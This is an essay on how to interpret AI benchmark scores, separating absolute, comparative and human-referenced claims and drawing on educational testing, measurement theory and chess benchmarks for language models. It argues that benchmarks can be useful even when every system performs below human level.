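# Absolute and comparative evaluation of AI systems, and whether a benchmark needs human-level performance to be useful

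## What a benchmark score can be used to claim

A benchmark in artificial intelligence (AI) is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. The tasks might be photographs to label, software faults to repair or questions from a medical examination. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) traces the word to land surveying, where a bench mark was a physical mark used as a reference point for measuring elevations. In business and public administration, benchmarking has since come to mean comparing firms or processes with one another. People read AI benchmark scores in both ways, as measurements against a fixed reference point and as rankings against other systems.

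Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) observe in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* that press releases and company blog posts, with results on benchmarks the companies select, have replaced peer-reviewed papers as the main way to establish and compare what models can do. In December 2023, for example, Google's chief executive said that a version of the company's Gemini model had "a score of 90.0%" on Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), a question-and-answer test of academic knowledge, and that this made it "the first model to outperform human experts" on the test. The Markup's *Everyone Is Judging AI by These Tests* (2024) quotes the remark as an example of bragging. The remark combines three claims, any of which could be true without the others: a level (90 percent), a rank (no other model had outperformed human experts) and a comparison with people.

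Critics often question the value of comparing AI systems on a benchmark when the best system answers only a third of the questions correctly and an ordinary person would answer most of them. When no people have taken the test, critics also question what a score of a third means. Defenders answer that a benchmark only has to show which system is better, and that it can do so at any level of performance. Often the two sides are arguing about different claims that the score might support. But the defenders' answer is incomplete, because some purposes require more than a ranking.

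### The parts of a benchmark

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, divide a benchmark into four parts: a learning problem, which specifies what the system has to produce; a dataset, split into training and evaluation portions; a metric, which turns answers into a score; and a public leaderboard, which ranks systems by score. Their example is MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. The system has to name the digit, and the metric is accuracy on the evaluation images. A leaderboard still tracks results, although the best methods now reach about 99.87 percent and researchers regard the problem as solved. Benchmarks for large language models mostly omit the training portion, because these models have usually finished training before they are tested.

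That list doesn't include a pass mark or human performance. A benchmark's designers may add a threshold for success or a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks, but a benchmark can be used for years without either. The omission goes back to the late 1980s, when DARPA, the US military research agency that had funded much early AI research, wanted to find out whether its grantees were making progress after two decades of large promises. It set them concrete problems with public data and scored them on data they had not seen. An agency doesn't need a human baseline to find out whether this year's programs beat last year's.

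The score itself is usually an average. Freiesleben and Zezulka write the error of a system f on an evaluation set of n items as

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where xᵢ is an item, yᵢ its correct answer and ℓ the error the metric assigns to the system's answer. Hardly anyone cares about those n items for their own sake. People want the expected error, the average the system would show on an endless supply of fresh items of the same kind, and the score estimates this well under three conditions: the system has not learned from the evaluation items, the items are independent draws from one source, and there are enough of them. Every claim discussed below leans on these conditions or some weaker version of them. Wider claims, such as that a system good at MNIST is good at reading handwriting, need further assumptions about how the items stand for the task.

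Psychologists who build intelligence tests start by defining a trait, then write items to measure it. Benchmark builders, according to *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), have the more practical aim of evaluating and ranking models, and often simply average accuracy across tasks. This is a sensible way to rank models, but it leaves open what the average measures, which makes it hard to say how much better one system is than another.

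### Two invented tests

Suppose three systems, A, B and C, and a group of people take two tests, each with ten thousand questions, so that none of the differences in their scores are due to luck.

| | System A | System B | System C | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First test | 12% | 19% | 31% | 85% |
| Second test | 96% | 97% | 98% | 70% |

Consider first a buyer, such as a firm that wants to automate invoice entry, and suppose that the test questions are a fair sample of its invoices. On the first test's results, C is the best system available, but the firm should probably buy nothing, because C would get more than two-thirds of the invoices wrong. That judgement depends on the job. If the task were to find a fault in a program, and a quick automatic check could confirm each find, a 31 percent success rate might be quite useful. On the second test's results, the firm should be interested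 in all three systems. On 100,000 invoices, its staff would make 30,000 mistakes, A 4,000 and C 2,000. A and C differ by only two percentage points, but C makes half as many errors. *Rethinking evaluation and relative performance* recommends thinking in errors for this reason, but concedes that the ratio alone also misleads. Going from 2 to 1 percent error and going from 40 to 20 percent both halve the errors, but users will notice only the second much.

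A researcher who wants to know whether a new training method works would instead choose the first test. It leaves a lot of room for improvement, the systems' scores are well apart, and the 85 percent that people reach is useful evidence that the questions have findable answers. The second test is close to its ceiling, the range where nearly every system succeeds and scores bunch together. The floor is the range where nearly every system fails. With ten thousand questions, the order of A, B and C is still visible, but C can gain at most two more points, and mistakes in the answer key could account for those. A benchmark is saturated once the leading systems score so near the ceiling that it no longer separates them. The second test is nearly saturated, even though people score low on it.

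Neither row is much help to a regulator who must decide whether to allow a system on the market. If the first test measures something the public needs, such as recognising the symptoms of a stroke, then all three systems presumably fail, and C's lead is irrelevant. If it measures something the public fears, such as breaking into computer networks, 31 percent may already be too high, even though human experts manage 85 percent, because a program can keep trying all night. On the second test, all three systems beat people by a wide margin, but they might still not be good enough. A railway signalling system that worked 98 percent of the time, for example, would be a disaster. In each case the regulator needs a threshold for acceptable performance, which the table doesn't provide.

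### Three kinds of claim

Here s(X) is the score of system X on a given test. A system's level is how well it does, and its rank is its place in the order of systems tested. An absolute claim is that a system reaches or misses a standard t fixed without reference to other systems or to people, so s(X) ≥ t or s(X) < t. A comparative claim is that one system is better than another on the test, s(X) > s(Y), whatever their levels. A human-referenced claim is that a system does worse than, as well as, or better than a stated group of people H, so s(X) is below, equal to or above s(H). The group should be specific, such as "twenty radiologists with five years' experience" rather than "humans".

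People often get the logical relations between these claims wrong. We can rank two systems if we know their levels on the same test, such as 19 and 31 percent, but we can't infer a system's level from its rank. System B is second on both of the invented tests, with 19 percent on one and 97 percent on the other, and someone who knew only its rank could not tell the two results apart. A system's rank can also change when the system itself hasn't. If a fourth system scores 25 percent on the first test, B drops to third.

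Comparisons do yield levels when one party's level is already known. If X beats Y, and Y reaches the threshold, then X reaches it too:

s(X) > s(Y) and s(Y) ≥ t, therefore s(X) ≥ t.

It also follows that if the best system misses the threshold, all the others do too. The same rule applies to human-referenced claims, which are comparisons between a system and people. Beating people shows that a system is adequate only if those people are themselves good enough. In the second test, people score 70 and every system scores higher. If the threshold is 60, the people meet it, so every system does too. If the threshold is 99, the people miss it, and so do the systems that beat them. We learn even less when a system scores below people. If s(X) < s(H) and s(H) ≥ t, X may or may not reach t. The people who score 85 on the first test, for example, may be far better than the job requires.

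A human baseline mostly adds familiarity. A hospital has long experience of what happens when trained nurses do a task and no such experience of System C, so it can interpret a comparison with nurses more easily than a score of 31 percent alone. This advantage explains much of the appeal of human baselines, but ranking Systems A, B and C does not require one.

### Where the first two claims come from

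Educational testers distinguished absolute from comparative claims sixty years ago, using the terms criterion-referenced and norm-referenced measurement. The difficulties they had recur almost unchanged in AI evaluation.

Robert Glaser, a psychologist at the University of Pittsburgh, had tested bomber crews during the Second World War. Testing was then norm-referenced, meaning that the tester compared each trainee's score with those of earlier trainees, the norm group, and reported that he stood at, say, the 98th percentile. This worked well for filling a limited number of places with the best applicants. Glaser later took up programmed instruction, in which students work in small steps through materials that are revised until they succeed. Nearly everybody then scored close to the top, so the scores no longer distinguished one student from another. W. James Popham, a leading figure in the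 field, tells this history in ASCD's *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (2014), an article for a teachers' magazine. In a 1963 paper, Glaser proposed comparing the score with a description of what the student should be able to do. In AI terms, his students had saturated the test, and he concluded that it could now support a different claim, about what a student can do rather than how he ranks.

In 1969, Popham and T. R. Husek defined criterion-referenced measures as those that establish a person's status with respect to some criterion, or performance standard. Dziuban and Vickery (1973), in *Criterion-Referenced Measurement*, report that Popham and Husek saw score variability as the basic difference between norm-referenced and criterion-referenced tests. A norm-referenced test needs scores to vary, whereas a criterion-referenced test can still be informative if everyone gets full marks.

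Popham's later article points out that, strictly, only the interpretation of a score is norm-referenced or criterion-referenced, although the early papers encouraged people to apply these terms to tests. His example is a spelling test sampled from 250 difficult words. A student who gets 90 percent right has mastered about 90 percent of the list, and the same score may put the student at the 30th, 78th or 98th percentile, depending on how the others did. The same distinction applies to AI benchmarks, though people argue over whether a benchmark is "absolute" or "relative" as if this were a property of the questions. A test may still suit one interpretation better than the other, and designers can build it with one in mind.

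Livingston (1980), in *Comments on criterion-referenced testing*, notes that Glaser's paper defined the new measures by "an absolute standard of quality" but described that standard both as the behaviour found at each point along a continuum of achievement and as a minimum level of performance. On the first reading, a criterion is a domain, such as the 250 words, and the score estimates how much of it the student commands. On the second, it is a cut-off that the student either passes or fails. Popham prefers the domain reading and regrets that people keep returning to the cut-off.

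*Standards and Criteria* (Glass, 1976) argues that experts can only set cut-off scores for mastery arbitrarily. Glass had met one specialist who set mastery at two-thirds of the items because he was "sort of" liberal, another who set it at 70 percent, and a third who set it at 90. None of them had asked how hard the items were, yet difficulty can vary widely even among items that test the same narrow skill. One standard reading test had two items on telling the letters "ir" from similar combinations. On that test, 56 percent of second-grade pupils could mark "firm" among "firm", "form" and "farm", while 88 percent could mark "girl" among "goal", "girl" and "grill". A rule such as "eight out of ten" is therefore harder to meet with items like the first. Similarly, seventh-grade pupils in New Jersey averaged 86 percent on addition set out vertically and 46 percent on addition set out horizontally.

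Glass's examples undermine any round number attached to a loosely specified test, and most AI benchmarks are loosely specified. A designer could raise System C's score from 31 percent to 90 by replacing the hard questions with easy ones. The argument is weaker when the threshold is based on consequences. A firm that can afford to correct 3,000 invoices in a hundred thousand has a non-arbitrary reason to demand 97 percent, provided the questions resemble its invoices. The argument also mostly doesn't affect the domain reading, since "spells about 90 percent of these words" needs no cut-off. Glass also cites the educationist Ralph Tyler, who set mastery at 85 percent and explained the missing 15 as an allowance for lapses common to all people. By the definitions above, that standard is only partly absolute, because the number is based on what people can do. Many thresholds that are treated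 as absolute were probably set in a similar way.

A norm-referenced score can compare an AI system with other systems, which gives a comparative claim, or with people, which gives a human-referenced one. School tests don't raise this choice because the students and the norm group are both people. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) argues that people are the better reference group because a population of language models is very volatile when the field moves so fast. Its method first scales items by the demands they make, such as quantitative reasoning, and then ties the scales to a human population. This seems right for following progress over years, but the volatility hardly matters when choosing between two models on sale this week.

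### Rankings, gaps and the Y-axis problem

The claims so far have concerned only more and less, but people also want to know how much more, and the theory of measurement limits what can be claimed. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, classified scales by which changes to the numbers preserve the information in them. An ordinal scale, such as the hardness of minerals, allows any change that preserves the order. An interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, allows only changes of the form x′ = ax + b, with a positive. For example, 10, 20 and 40 degrees Celsius are 50, 68 and 104 degrees Fahrenheit. The second gap is twice the first on both scales, but the ratio of the first two temperatures changes, since 68 is not twice 50. Preserving ratios requires a ratio scale, such as length or counting, which has a true zero and allows only multiplication by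 a constant. Narens (1981) gives the same definitions in exact form and warns that assuming a type of scale means making empirical assumptions about the thing measured.

The number of correct answers is a count, so it sits on a ratio scale, and System C did answer more than twice as many questions correctly as A. If the score is treated as a measure of mathematical ability or intelligence, one can usually defend only the claim that a higher score goes with more of it. Stevens proposed a check: if the numbers serve their purpose equally well after being squared, they never formed an interval scale. This check can be applied to the scores from the first invented test, using square roots as well as squares.

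| First test | A | B | C | People | C as a share of the human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percent correct | 12 | 19 | 31 | 85 | 36% |
| Squared | 144 | 361 | 961 | 7,225 | 13% |
| Square root | 3.5 | 4.4 | 5.6 | 9.2 | 60% |

Every row has the same order, with people on top. But C is about a third of the way to human level in one row, an eighth in another and well past halfway in the last. If the score only indicates the order of ability, no row is more correct than the others. The relative sizes of the gaps between systems also depend on the scale. In percentages, the step from B to C (12 points) is much larger than the step from A to B (7 points), but after taking logarithms the two are nearly equal.

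In *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, Lizka (2026) criticizes the common practice of charting benchmark scores over time. Most benchmarks, she argues, are grab-bags of tasks scored by the fraction completed. Such scores can support loose rankings of models and milestones, meaning whether a model can do a particular thing yet. They are very unreliable grounds for saying that progress is slowing, that a new model was a major leap, or that systems are "more than halfway to superhuman coding skills", because the size of a score increase depends on how the designer distributed the tasks by difficulty. A small improvement in ability will raise the score sharply if many tasks are about equally difficult, while a large improvement will barely raise it across a range of difficulty with few tasks.

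Her example is FrontierMath, whose original three tiers contain 300 hard mathematical problems. A model that goes from 30 to 50 percent has solved 60 more problems. It may have become much better at mathematics, or it may have picked up one technique that happens to solve 60 similar problems. To find out, one has to look at which problems it solved, and that means treating the benchmark as a collection of test cases rather than as a measuring scale.

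All three kinds of claim, in their basic form, withstand this argument. If g is any increasing function, then s(X) ≥ t exactly when g(s(X)) ≥ g(t), so a system that passes before rescaling also passes afterwards, provided the threshold is rescaled too. "C beats B" and "people beat C" also remain true. Claims about distance do not hold up under rescaling, such as that a system is halfway to human level, is twice as capable as another, or took a bigger step than last year's. As a middle course, one reader who replied to *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* argued that "better than X percent of humans" on a task people care about is a reasonable measure and about the best available. Stevens's scheme partly supports this, since it allows percentiles on an ordinal scale. A system at the 60th percentile of accountants stays there under any increasing rescaling of the scores. But moving from the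 50th percentile to the 60th need not be as large an improvement as moving from the 89th to the 99th.

Lizka is less critical of measures that estimate a real quantity directly, such as the time horizons published by the evaluation group METR, which give the length of software task, in human working time, that a model can usually complete; uplift studies, which measure how much faster people work with AI help; and the profits an AI agent earns. She also accepts units that belong to the activity itself, such as Elo ratings, which express a player's strength through its chances of winning, and Brier scores, which measure the accuracy of probability forecasts. She cautiously accepts unusually careful collections of tasks too. Her example is GDPval, which is meant to sample knowledge work representatively and in which judges compare AI and human output without knowing which is which.

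Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, thinks these exemptions are too generous. Someone who scores 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than someone who scores 4, but it would be absurd to call them 50 percent better. Lewis holds that the units Lizka accepts have the same defect when they are read as measures of capability. Elo ratings rest on a true scale of winning odds, but being likely to win is not the same as being good, except in contests where winning is all that counts. Time horizons have a true zero and meaningful ratios, but they still give odd results. On METR's figures, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. If capability were proportional to the horizon, that single update would be a greater advance than everything from the beginning of computing up to Opus 4.5.

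Neither author disputes that a time-horizon benchmark measures time horizons well. They disagree only about whether the quantity on the axis is the one the reader cares about, and for some readers it is. The firm with the invoices wants to know how many mistakes it will have to correct. The percentage measures that directly, and 2,000 errors are half as many to correct as 4,000. Lewis is right, however, about "AI capability" in general, for which nobody has a unit.

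Statistical models can seem to supply the missing unit. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places systems and benchmarks on one scale by means of the formula

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)),

in which C_m is the capability of model m, D_b the difficulty of benchmark b, α_b a slope that reflects how widely the benchmark's tasks spread in difficulty, and σ an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. The formula gives a precise picture of floor and ceiling. Set the slope to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent, and one unit more takes it to 73. A model four units above the difficulty scores 98.2 percent, and one unit more takes it to 99.3. An equal gain in capability is worth 23 points in the middle of the test and about one point at the top. Applied to the invented tests, again with a slope of 1 for each, the formula makes the two points between A and C on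 the second test a larger difference (0.71 units) than the twelve points between B and C on the first (0.65).

The 0.71 depends on the choice of curve, so it isn't a discovery about A and C. As Lewis points out, that choice alone determines how the units are spaced, and other curves can fit the scores about as well. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) reports the same objection from the literature on human testing: any order-preserving transformation of the estimated ability yields an equally valid model. With any curve of this general shape, however, bunched scores near either end are poor evidence of equal ability.

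Even the order is less secure than the word "ordinal" suggests. Perrier (2025) explains in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* that putting systems on a scale requires a relation, such as "at least as capable as", that behaves like "greater than or equal to" among numbers. If X is at least as capable as Y, and Y as Z, then X must be at least as capable as Z. When ability has several parts, this may fail, or hold only because someone chose the weights. Lizka gives a case from December 2025, when one of two Gemini 3 models solved about 40 percent of the problems in FrontierMath's first three tiers and 20 percent of those in an extra-difficult fourth, while the other solved about 60 percent and 5 percent. Someone has to choose how much the fourth tier counts. The second model leads overall if it counts for less than four-sevenths of the total, and the first leads if it counts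 for more.

### Some hard cases

One answer can be better than another without being good, just as the taller of two children need not be tall. If two jokes are unfunny but one is slightly less bad, we can claim that it is the better joke but not that it is a good one. A comparison also doesn't require absolute scores. A judge, meaning a person or model that grades answers which have no automatic check, can prefer one joke without scoring either or asking whether a professional comedian would do better. People rank informal efforts this way, such as models' drawings of a pelican on a bicycle. The judge must still be able to tell the jokes apart. If both are so bad that the choice is a coin toss, the pair is at the floor and supports no comparative claim.

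A test that everyone passes can still certify that each person has reached a standard, as a driving test does, though it may well be useless for comparing them. That depends on how the scores are spread. If the pass mark is 60 and the candidates score 65, 80 and 95, everyone passes and the test still ranks them. It stops ranking them only when the scores crowd together near the top, as they had for Glaser's students. Even a perfect score does not prove complete mastery, since a student can spell all 25 words in a sample and misspell a word outside it.

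A score below random guessing is the most instructive of these cases. Suppose the first invented test offers four options per question. Blind guessing would average 25 percent, which is higher than both A (12) and B (19). On a test of one hundred questions, a guesser's score typically differs from 25 by about four points, so 19 could be bad luck, but 12 is very unlikely to be. On ten thousand questions, the typical difference is less than half a point, so luck explains neither score. Something systematic must then be lowering the scores, perhaps wrong options designed to look right or replies in a form that the scoring rule rejects.

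The claim that B beats A is true of their scores, but it would be rash to conclude that B knows more, because a program that chose at random would beat them both and knows nothing. An absolute claim also needs care, since random guessing scores 25 percent on this test, not zero. *Rethinking evaluation and relative performance* proposes dividing a system's error by the error of a trivial baseline, so that a result of 1 means no better than the baseline. System C, with 69 percent error against the guesser's 75, gets 0.92. It has removed only 8 percent of the guesser's mistakes, which is much less impressive than 31 percent correct sounds. The essay recommends discarding any system that does no better than the baseline. That is sound advice for a buyer, but a researcher might want to keep A, because a system that is reliably wrong has some information about the right answers, and on a test with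 two options one could simply reverse its answers.

Sometimes the distance from the baseline is the main finding. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, which Freiesleben and Zezulka describe, 160 models predicted outcomes in the lives of 15-year-olds from surveys of more than 4,200 families over 15 years. The metric gave 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for doing no better than predicting the average of the training data. The best models reached 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for school grades and 0.03 for job loss. Sociologists had little interest in how the models ranked on each outcome. They wanted to know why all the models had done so badly, and whether such outcomes are unpredictable in principle. Low scores alone cannot establish that they are, because the sample might have been too small, the models too similar, or the survey missing important questions.

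## The argument that a benchmark needs human-level performance

In the Fragile Families Challenge, sociologists learned something from 160 models that nearly all did badly. Many people would call that an exception. They regard a contest between systems worse than an ordinary person as a waste of effort, though they seldom spell out why. The reasoning seems to be this:

Premise 1: A benchmark is useful only if its result can change a decision or a belief that matters.

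Premise 2: What matters is whether a system can do the work in a person's place.

Premise 3: A ranking of systems that all fall short of people does not show whether any of them can do this.

Conclusion: A benchmark on which every system falls short of people is useless.

The conclusion follows only if Premise 2 means that nothing else matters. The argument also wrongly moves from a claim about a ranking, in Premise 3, to a conclusion about the whole benchmark. In the first invented test, people far outscored every system. An employer who sees those results learns that no system is ready to take over the work, which is worth knowing according to Premise 2. A defender of the argument can still draw the weaker conclusion that the order of the failing systems is useless, and this is the version worth testing.

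Chess is a good test of this argument because its players vary so widely in strength. They range from programs that pick legal moves at random to dedicated chess engines, which are far stronger than any human champion. Language models started near the bottom of this range in 2024 and have since become stronger than most amateurs.

### Whether a result has to matter

The requirement that a result should be able to change a decision or a belief is weaker than it sounds. A test that every system fails can still meet it, because we have to apply the requirement before anyone knows the scores, and the failure may surprise everybody. Saplin describes such a case in *Can LLMs Play Chess?* In 2024 he had two language models play each other, and neither could win. He then replaced one of them with a program that picks any legal move at random. None of the 13 models he tried, including GPT-4o and Claude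 3.5 Sonnet, won a single game. Random play is enough to win some games against this opponent, since White wins 10.5 percent of the games when two random movers play each other. The leading engine, Stockfish, beat the random mover every time, in 32 moves on average, with a tenth of a millisecond per move.

Saplin had planned to publish a table of chess ratings. His benchmark, though at the very bottom of the human range, lowered his opinion of what language models could do, and he could run it again on the next model.

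This premise seems sound, partly because it excludes so little. Even a researcher who runs a long-solved benchmark to check that her code works uses the result to make a decision. The argument depends almost entirely on what counts as mattering.

### Purposes other than replacing people

Some readers of a benchmark do want to know whether AI can replace human workers. They include the firm with the invoices and an economist forecasting which occupations AI will take over. The argument would be strong if they were the only people who used benchmarks.

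Most people who consult a benchmark want to choose between models. A developer building a program that acts for its users, for example, has to pick one of the models on sale, and will often keep a person in charge of the result. *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) turned the contest against a random mover into a benchmark that is useful for this choice. The model plays Black and can ask for the board, ask for a list of legal moves, or submit a move. It sees no record of earlier moves. It forfeits if it fails three times in a row to give a valid reply, or if it takes ten turns of conversation without moving. The game is a draw after 100 moves by each side.

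Kolasani and colleagues tested more than 50 models, with 30 games for each. Among those that scored anything, the 15 reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, won 45.4 percent of their games on average. The other 29 averaged 0.7 percent. Only one model, OpenAI's o3 at medium effort, won all 30. These results are poor even by the standard of a beginner at chess, but they include failure rates that would be useful to a developer who needs a model to call tools in a fixed format. OpenAI's o3-mini at low effort lost 36.7 percent of its games by failing to follow the instructions, DeepSeek-R1 lost 60 percent that way, and o3 at low effort lost none. Thirty games are too few for a fine ranking, but the researchers only used this phase to decide which models were worth testing against a real engine.

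Researchers comparing methods don't need human-level performance either. In LLM Chess, a blunder is a move that cuts the player's estimated chance of winning by at least 30 percentage points. GPT-4.1-mini, which is not a reasoning model, blundered on 31.3 percent of its moves. OpenAI's o4-mini blundered on 11.2 percent at low effort and 4.2 percent at medium effort, so thinking longer helped. Kolasani and colleagues also had several copies of o4-mini propose moves and another copy choose among them. Three proposers did better than a single o4-mini at medium effort, but five did slightly worse than three, and neither setup helped as much as letting one model think longer. The opponent in these games was an engine at its weakest setting, about the level of a beginner.

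*ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) provides a similar example for training. None of the 13 models tested could beat Maia-1100, an engine that plays like a human amateur, and some lost to an opponent that moved at random. But Qwen3-8B, a small model, improved substantially after further training on chess and came close to much larger reasoning models. The researchers could tell whether their training method worked without any model reaching amateur strength.

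Anyone who wants to track progress has even less reason to wait for human-level scores. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* records that the leading models gained 30 percentage points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of questions meant to be hard for AI and to favour human experts. It also observes that tests intended to last for years now saturate within months. Suppose experts score 90 percent on a benchmark that saturates at about 95. If its results were useful only from human level upwards, the benchmark would be useful only while models improved from 90 to 95 percent. Ignoring their rise from 5 to 90 percent seems odd, because it would mean discarding most of the evidence about how fast the field is moving.

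Chess results show what we would lose by requiring human-level performance. In January 2025, Saplin reported that OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini were the first models to beat the random mover with what looked like real chess. In September he added that the newest models, such as GPT-5, could beat an average player on chess.com, a popular playing site. *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, the newest chess standings, covers models released up to November 2026. It puts Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first among language models, at 2243 on the scale of Lichess, another playing site, or roughly 2132 on the world chess federation's scale. That is the level of a strong club player, still far from a champion. The list also puts 20 language-model entries above Maia-1100, which no model in the ChessArena tests could beat, presumably because those tests used older models. The ratings at the top are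 uncertain. Gemini 4 Carbon had played 13 rated games at the setting that leads the list, and its 95 percent interval runs from 2038 to 2449.

Regulators who fear an AI ability have the strongest reason to look at weak performances, because a warning that comes once systems already match experts is late. In chess, about eight months passed between models' first meaningful wins against an opponent playing random moves and their wins against an average online player. Regulators can't safely extrapolate such a trend by drawing a line through the scores, for the reasons Lizka gives, but they can use the dates when models passed particular milestones.

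The chess record is also a problem for this defence. A reader told Saplin that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI model from 2023, already played at a rating of about 1750. The Lichess-based list rates it at 1643 over 118 games, above most of the models released in 2025. Saplin's set-up could not run it because it continues a text rather than holding a conversation. Anyone who relied on LLM Chess for a warning would have concluded in 2024 that language models could not play chess, although one had been playing decently for a year. A low score is a reliable warning only about the systems tested, in the way they were tested.

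### What a ranking of weak players shows

The remaining premise is that a ranking of systems that all fall short of people can't show whether any of them could replace a person. This is true of a ranking alone. For example, in August 2025 Google's data-science platform Kaggle launched Game Arena, a public site where AI models play games against each other, with a knockout tournament among eight language models. OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 by four games to nil in the final. The result showed that o3 was the better player that day, but not whether either model played well.

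People who watched o3 play Grok 4 thought both played badly. In *LLM chess*, McShane (2025), the chess columnist of *The Spectator*, calls the quality of play "woeful" and prints a game from the final in which o3 blundered its queen for a bishop on move 12 and Grok 4 lost its queen to a simple fork four moves later. TechRadar's *OpenAI o3 checkmates Grok in a chess showdown* describes the former world champion Magnus Carlsen's commentary as derisive. But most of the games at least ended in checkmate instead of disqualification for illegal moves, and McShane thought them a huge step forward from a couple of years before. His column contains all three kinds of judgement, and they don't conflict: o3 is better than Grok 4, both are poor players, and both are much better than their predecessors.

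The premise fails once the ranking includes a player whose strength we already know. Kolasani and colleagues played their best models against Dragon 1, an engine with adjustable skill. Its weakest setting corresponds to a rating of about 250 on chess.com, and each further setting adds about 125. If a model can match one setting but loses to the next, we know its level as well as its rank. This method gave o3 at low effort a rating of 758. Game Arena's table, based on more than 40 games between each pair of models, also included estimates on a human scale. Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* (2025) lists them as 1686 for o3 and 1395 for Grok 4. Carlsen estimated about 1200 for o3 and 800 for Grok 4, according to The Independent's *Grok vs OpenAI*.

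| Estimate of o3's strength | Rating | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Kolasani and colleagues, low effort | 758 | chess.com, by way of the Dragon engine |
| Carlsen, in The Independent | about 1200 | a champion's judgement |
| *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* | 1334 | Lichess, by way of several engines |
| Game Arena, in Chessdom | 1686 | estimated human rating |

The estimates span more than 900 points, which in chess is the difference between a novice and a good club player. Some of the spread comes from the settings, since the lowest figure is for o3 at low effort, and some comes from the scales. According to the notes to the *LLM Chess Leaderboard*, ratings from different pools of players are not comparable. Carlsen's estimates of the finalists' strength differed from Game Arena's by hundreds of points, but both put the same finalist ahead.

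Later standings follow the same pattern. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had the top chess ratings on Game Arena in February 2026. *AI Benchmark Digest* (Doroshenko, 2026) recorded that their successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had taken first place by early April with 1415 points, 101 ahead of Gemini 3 Pro. Three weeks later, the digest listed the same model first among 265 on a different chess leaderboard, with 1869 points. The two leaderboards use different scales, so the higher score does not show that the model improved.

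Translating these results into human terms does require human data, which enters indirectly. Dragon's settings, and the Maia engines that help fix the Lichess-based scale, have human ratings because they play people or imitate them. A scale built only from machines would still have the random mover at the bottom and Stockfish at the top. That is enough to show whether a model has improved, but not whether it could challenge a casual human player.

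### Scores without data on people

Some critics reject the replacement argument's conclusion but reach a similar one for a different reason. They think nobody can interpret a benchmark score without knowing how well people do. The designers of Starburst, a game in which the player works out the laws of physics of an invented universe from observations of its sky, argue at length that data on people is the only way to calibrate scores on nearly every benchmark. Ideally, they would have the full distribution of scores in a representative sample and know how those scores vary with age, education or experience. Where most people would score near zero, as on research mathematics, they would accept distributions for narrower groups, such as undergraduates and postdoctoral researchers.

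They are especially scathing about the single figure that many benchmarks publish as "human performance". A model that scores 20 percent better than the average person could be at the 60th percentile or above everyone alive, depending on how widely people's scores vary. They point out that whoever calculated the average must have had the individual scores and could have published them. Without those scores, a commentator can present a low-sounding result as a failure or a high-sounding one as a triumph, regardless of whether the model beats most people.

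Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* shows how much a human baseline can matter. The benchmark has 100 positions, each with one best move as judged by the chess engine Stockfish. When Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published it in December 2025, the best model scored under 40 percent, which sounds poor. Epoch AI then asked five experienced players to try a sample of 20 puzzles each.

| Player's rating | Correct |
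|---|---|
| 2400 | 75% |
| 2265 | 50% |
| 2035 | 75% |
| 2000 (online rating) | 40% |
| 1700 | 47% |

An online player rated 2000, who would beat nearly everyone who has learned the game, got 40 percent. The best model's score looks much more respectable next to that. The sample was also somewhat harder than the full set, since models averaged 5.4 points lower on it. A single "human performance" figure would have hidden most of this. The mean of the five players is 57 percent, which none of them scored, and their scores don't follow the order of their ratings. With only 20 puzzles each, luck typically moves a score by about 11 points, so the results are only weak evidence that the player rated 2035 is better at such puzzles than the one rated 2265.

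LLM Chess is also vague about which people it compares models with. Kolasani and colleagues describe o3's rating of 758 as slightly above the average, but in the same sentence say it shows how far language models lag behind general human play. These claims are hard to reconcile unless "general human play" means something other than the play of the average chess.com player.

The Starburst designers are right about human-referenced claims, and right that many published baselines are too thin to support them. But their argument doesn't apply to comparative claims. We can learn that o3 beats Grok 4, or that a new training method halves the number of blunders, without testing any people. Some claims about a model's level of performance don't need a human baseline either. The invoice firm can interpret a 2 percent error rate by working out what the errors cost, and a chess model that wins 2 percent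 of its games against a random mover is bad at chess by any standard.

The designers also apply their claim less strictly to their own test. A game of Starburst takes a person between 5 and 50 hours, and they admit they have very little human data. Part of their case for the test is that the models ranked in the order they expected and improved steadily from one generation to the next. This is sensible evidence, and most of it is comparative. Their test shouldn't be dismissed for lacking the distributions they demand of everyone else.

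Proponents of human data have one further argument that seems strong, which is that the public finds "the model did better than nine accountants out of ten" harder to dismiss than "the model scored 60 percent". That is a reason to collect such data when the aim is to persuade people, but it doesn't affect whether the ranking was informative before anyone collected it.

### Knowing what a test measures

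A more philosophical objection is that we know what a test measures only from how people perform on it. We believe that a vocabulary test measures verbal ability because people who do well on it also read and write well. Without human results, or if models behave unlike any person on the test, the score might measure anything, and "better" would have no meaning. The Starburst designers hold a version of this view. They recommend developing a test of intelligence on people first, because our intuitions about people are sounder, and they expect that a test which measures intelligence properly in people will also work for models.

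Their best example counts against their argument. OpenAI's o3 scored 136 on the Norwegian Mensa IQ test, which would put a person in roughly the top 1 percent. They regard this as absurd and conclude that IQ tests must be imperfect for people too. Perhaps they are, but IQ tests are among the tests that psychologists have studied longest and on the most people. If a century of human data did not establish what an IQ score means for o3, then human data isn't sufficient. The designers also noticed the problem by looking at the model, not at people.

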